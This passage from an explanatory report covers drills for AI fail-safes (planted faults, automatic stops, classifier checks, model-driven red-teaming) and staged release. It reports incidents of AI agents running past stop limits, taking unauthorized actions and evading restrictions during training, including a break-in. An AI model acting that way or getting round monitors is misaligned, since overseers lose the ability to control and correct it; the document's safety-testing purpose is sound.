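In a drill, the operator triggers the warning deliberately by introducing a fault, such as a crashed monitor or a planted example of misconduct, and checks whether the system reaches its fallback in time. The test does not depend on the model's willingness to misbehave, so evaluation awareness matters less. For example, if a gateway is supposed to revoke an agent's access after 60 seconds of silence, the agent's beliefs about what is happening do not affect whether the gateway works.

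The cases from 2026 suggest several drills that might have found weaknesses earlier.

| Deliberate fault | What should happen | Case that the drill might have caught |
|---|---|---|
| Send known dangerous examples through every classifier | Each classifier raises an alarm | A gap in Anthropic's classifiers that went unnoticed for 11 months |
| Trigger the automatic stop while an agent is working | The agent stops within the time limit | The OpenAI agent that ran on for over two hours |
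| Give an agent an impossible task | The agent reports the problem and stops | The unsolved tasks in OpenAI's July tests |
| Report a suspicious log to a junior team | The report reaches somebody who can stop the run | The early signs that OpenAI missed in May |

The classifier gap described in the commentary on Anthropic's assessment led the company to raise one of its earlier risk ratings. Planting an example each month could have exposed the gap in a few weeks, if the example had fallen within it.

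One successful drill proves little. If an automatic stop fails on one use in 50, ten drills have only an 18% chance of revealing the fault, and a 95% chance would require 149 drills. Running that many drills on a switch is practical if the operator automates them. Drills that involve people are slower and more disruptive, but they can uncover problems on the first attempt, such as a phone number that nobody answers.

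RAND's 2025 report *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* recommends that developers and governments settle in advance how they will detect a loss of control, who must be told, and how they will contain it. OpenAI's new rules address part of this by setting out when staff must escalate a concern and who may stop or restart a run. California has also recommended that independent bodies test shutdown procedures. A written plan is not enough, because staff may abandon it, as Cruise's did.

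Planted faults resemble random failures more than strategic ones, so a team that also wants to know whether a capable system could get past the fail-safe has to assign an attacker to try. OpenAI is using its own models to continuously attack simulations of the barriers around its research systems. This can find gaps faster than human testers would, and it partly keeps pace with the models because the attacker improves with every release. It will miss any weakness that the attacking model fails to find or chooses not to report.

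### Releasing in stages

Staged release applies the same idea to real work. The operator gives a new system to a few users, watches for failures and expands access only if the results are good. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic have released models to selected partners first, slowed some releases and paused some training.

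The number of failures an operator should be prepared for at each stage depends on how large that stage is relative to the one before. After n tasks without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n. If the next stage is ten times as large, the operator should be prepared for up to 30 failures. If it is twice as large, the figure is six. Small steps therefore keep unexpected failures manageable when each one is minor and somebody notices it, but they help much less when a single failure would be a catastrophe.

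An early release stage is also a poor test of later ones if its conditions differ from theirs. According to Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Argon is Alphabet's most advanced model yet*, Google released Argon first to trusted cybersecurity specialists and planned to give them a version without the restrictions on cyberattacks that ordinary users would face. This makes sense because defenders need the model's full ability to find weaknesses before attackers do, but their experience will show little about how well the restrictions work.

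Release may also come too late to serve as the first stage. The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in was never meant for the public, and it began evading its restrictions during training. An operator that waits until release to limit a system's access has already let it act inside the company for months. OpenAI has since held back its largest planned training run while it does smaller ones to see how its models behave and whether its safeguards work.
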